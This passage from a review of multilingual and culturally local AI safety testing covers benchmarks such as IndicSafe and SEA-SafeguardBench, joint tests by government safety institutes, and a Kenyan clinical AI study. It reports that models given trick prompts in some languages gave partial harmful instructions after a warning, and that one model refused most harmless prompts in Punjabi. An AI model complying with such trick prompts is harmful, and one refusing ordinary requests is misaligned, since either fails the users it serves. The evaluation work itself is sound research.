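Four recent test sets combine these approaches differently. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) contains 500 prompts about South Asian subjects such as caste and religion, which researchers wrote in English and native speakers translated into 12 languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* contains both translated English tests and items about seven Southeast Asian countries. Choi and colleagues had AI models draft items for each country, and native speakers chose the best. For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), teams in six Asia-Pacific countries and territories drew on local knowledge to pair short questions with pictures, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photograph of a clock. The question is harmless in most places, but in Chinese the phrase for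 giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral.

The table uses kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, on both of which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Test set | Prompts | Who wrote them | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 6,000 | Researchers, with human translators | GPT-4o, with 18 bilingual people checking 3,000 answers | Kappa of 0.64 between judge and people |
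| *SEA-SafeguardBench* | 13,830 | Authors of older English tests, local residents, and an AI model using templates | Four local people per item in the part on local norms | High for safe and harmful items, lower for sensitive ones |
| Choi and colleagues | 5,500 | AI models, with two native speakers per country selecting | GPT-5.2, with one native speaker in each of seven countries checking a sample | Kappa of 0.66 on harmful requests and 0.75 on cultural ones |
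| Parrish and colleagues | 6,448 | Local teams in English, with human translators | Three local people per answer for a sample, and a group of AI judges | Alpha of 0.35 to 1.00 between people; AI judges missed 61–68% of violations in models that had few |

### How much is lost in translation

*SEA-SafeguardBench* gives the clearest comparison of the effects of language and local knowledge. It tests safeguards, models that label requests and answers as safe or harmful. On ordinary safety questions, safeguards scored about six points lower out of 100 in Southeast Asian languages than in English. On requests that depended on local norms, they scored about 36 points lower than on ordinary ones, even when both were in English.

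That second figure is misleading, because a safeguard that guessed at random would score roughly the percentage of items that are harmful. That percentage was 58% for the ordinary requests and 22% for those about local norms, so guessing would produce a fall of 36 points. The results for answers are more reliable, because the benchmark counted similar shares as harmful in both sets (42% and 38%) and scores still fell by 21 points. Not knowing the local norms therefore seems to be a bigger problem for safeguards than the language, though the headline figure overstates the problem.

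A test written by local residents is not necessarily harder. Residents also wrote pairs of clearly safe and clearly harmful requests about local festivals, places and public figures, and most safeguards did better on these than on the ordinary questions. They had trouble with requests that were harmful only because of a local norm. Telling the safeguards to consider the country's norms raised the score of one model, which had been trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points on such requests in the local languages. The same instruction slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and a Llama model, which suggests that it works only if the model already knows the norms.

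Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a much larger effect of language. A model's answers to translations of the same prompt all received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time.

This exaggerates the problem, because requiring all 12 labels to match is a very demanding standard. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The judge's mistakes also count as disagreement. In a sample of 400 answers, it called 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors were independent, a model that behaved identically in every language would still appear consistent on only about a fifth of the prompts (0.88¹²). The same paper gives the ten models consistency scores between 58% and 85%, which suggests a real but much smaller problem.

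The experiment also limited every answer to 200 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Models often need more tokens per word in languages such as Odia and Kannada, so the limit may have cut off answers in these languages after fewer words. The judge labelled one Kannada answer "ambiguous" partly because it was incomplete, so the limit may explain some of the high rates of ambiguity in these languages. Other differences are too large for the limit to explain, such as a small Mistral model refusing 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, about twice its rate in Bengali.

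Careful translation still leaves errors. Reviewers checked 720 of the translated prompts and replaced 28, or about 4%. If the unreviewed prompts had errors at the same rate, about 200 of them were faulty. A good translation can also leave the setting unchanged, since a prompt about the Indian Army is still about India when someone asks it in Nepali.

### Judges who know the place

AI judges make large local tests affordable, but they can miss many of the violations the tests are meant to find. Parrish and colleagues combined several AI judges, tuned their instructions on human ratings and sent cases with uncertain verdicts to people. On models that rarely broke local rules, the judges still missed about two thirds of the violations that human raters had found. If such a model broke the rules in 9% of its answers, the judges would flag about 3%, not counting false alarms. The researchers rightly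 recommend using the judges to sort and analyse cases, not to replace local people.

The local raters didn't always agree with each other either. Alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. The questions were similar, so such a large gap could come from differences in how the groups worked, and the researchers warn that their procedures for combining ratings did differ. In Korea, alpha was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Language may not explain this difference, because the raters also changed. A contractor supplied the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the paper's own authors, mostly graduate students, rated the Korean ones.

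A group of local raters can also leave out much of a country's population. Singapore's raters were Malay and Tamil speakers, with none from the Chinese majority, and all of India's Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu. The 50 people who worked on *SEA-SafeguardBench* were all students at leading universities. They may know their countries' taboos well but know little about what a farmer would ask.

In the test by Choi and colleagues, an AI model with web search listed local customs and laws, and native speakers could then reject bad items. The list would probably have left out any taboo that nobody had written about online. To find such gaps, a developer should ask local people what the list should include before showing them a draft.

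Local judges are especially useful for telling a safe answer from a useless one. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that developers had built for particular countries. Of the seven that gave in to harmful requests least often, four produced irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than proper refusals. A score that counts only harmful answers would therefore rate a model as safer when it fails to understand the question.

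### Joint tests by governments

Government AI safety institutes have also tested models together. Singapore's institute led one exercise, with others from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes the exercise's aim as finding out whether results change when testers translate exactly the same prompt. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

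The institutes started with 699 English prompts about crime, privacy, copying protected work and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They translated these into nine other languages, or checked machine translations, which produced over 6,000 translated prompts. Singapore ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the prompts, and an AI judge labelled the answers. Each institute then had people check the labels in languages its staff knew, and the human verdict counted whenever the two disagreed.

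The models were usually slightly less safe in other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, than in English. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. Protection against attempts to trick the models was weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A rater who read only the opening sentence could easily have approved such an answer.

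Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative, which is fair because most languages had few annotators, the results come from a single run, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Translation also caused problems, since English names in the middle of a translated prompt made it read like a mixture of two languages. Some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom people elsewhere may not know. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to refuse without a blunt "no", which would seem impolite, so a judge who expects one could miscount refusals.

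*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three of the network's published exercises. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from checking answers to designing tasks. In a later exercise on AI agents, its researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the published records don't show Kenya running a model in any of the exercises, though the institutes that led them did. Adan and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove Kenya was unable to repeat the tests. Being able to run tests still matters for continuing oversight, because an institute that can only write them has to wait for someone else to check the next version of a model.

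### An AI tool in Nairobi's clinics

All of these tests assess what a model writes, but a study in Kenya also measured what happened when people used one at work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates AI Consult, which the Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, depending on whether it detects a possible mistake, but the clinician still makes every decision.

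The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. A panel of 108 independent physicians, 29 of them based in Kenya, then looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

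Patients' reports were less conclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tool may still have helped, but reliably detecting a difference that small would take replies from about 24,000 patients per group, more than the whole study included. The case for AI Consult therefore depends mainly on the physicians' ratings.

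The physicians who rated the care read written records, as other raters read transcripts, and never saw the patients. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the drop in errors may have come from clinicians recording questions that others asked but didn't write down. This seems most likely for history-taking errors, which fell by 32%. The result for treatment is more convincing, because a missing note can't so easily explain a wrong prescription.

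To make the tool work, Penda gave the model Kenyan clinical guidelines and information about local conditions. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for help, so Penda redesigned the tool to run in the background and interrupt only when it found a likely problem. Clinicians still often left red warnings unresolved at first, so Penda used coaching and enthusiastic colleagues to encourage them to respond. Raters who approved GPT-4o's medical answers could not have predicted any of this. The benefit came from the model together with the guidelines, design and coaching, so another clinic that installed only the model shouldn't expect the same result.

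*HealthBench*, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, shows how developers can test a model without being where it is used. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, most of them synthetic. For each one, physicians wrote criteria for a good reply, such as whether it asks for a missing fact or recommends emergency care. The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries, and one part of the test checks whether a reply suits local resources and diseases. An AI model grades replies against the criteria, and its grades agree with physicians' about as well as physicians' grades agree with each other.

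A developer can run *HealthBench* on a new model in hours and compare it fairly with older ones, whereas a study like Penda's takes months, and few people may still use the model by the time it ends. *HealthBench* can detect that a reply omits malaria, but not that a clinic has run out of malaria tests or that its staff have stopped reading the warnings. A sensible developer would use it to reject unsuitable models quickly, then study the remaining ones where people will use them. Even the Penda result comes from one chain of clinics in a capital city, so a rural clinic near Kisumu would need at least a small trial of its own.

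### Privacy, and settings that change

To report results by group, a developer has to know who belongs to each group. That can mean recording someone's religion, caste or HIV status, which many people would reasonably refuse to share with a chatbot company. Removing names is not enough to protect people's privacy when the groups are small. If a report states that the model gave bad advice to two of the three pregnant patients at a clinic, the staff can probably work out who they were. Withholding results for groups of fewer than, say, ten people would protect those patients, but readers would then be unable to see how well the model serves small groups, which is also the problem with reporting only an average.

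Invented cases avoid the privacy problem for groups whose needs local professionals know well. Alternatively, the clinic can run the test on its own computers and send the developer only the totals. For this, a clinic or national institute must be able to run the model itself, so the gap Adan and colleagues describe affects patients' privacy as well as the institute's independence.

A test can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. Parrish and colleagues include a question about packing an e-cigarette for a trip. Bringing one into Singapore is illegal, and the correct answer depends on the law on the day of travel. Parrish and colleagues describe their ratings as a record of one moment and recommend collecting new ones periodically. Other answers can become wrong when, for example, a medicine stops working against the local strain of malaria or a clinic closes permanently.

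Repeating the full test for every release would be expensive at 370 cases per group, so the developer can keep a small set of local cases for each place and rerun it on every new version of the model. Thirty cases would be enough to detect a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 60%, but not a fall to 90%. People who live in each place should review its cases on a fixed schedule, and immediately after a new law or an outbreak. The developer should keep some cases out of training so that they remain an independent test.
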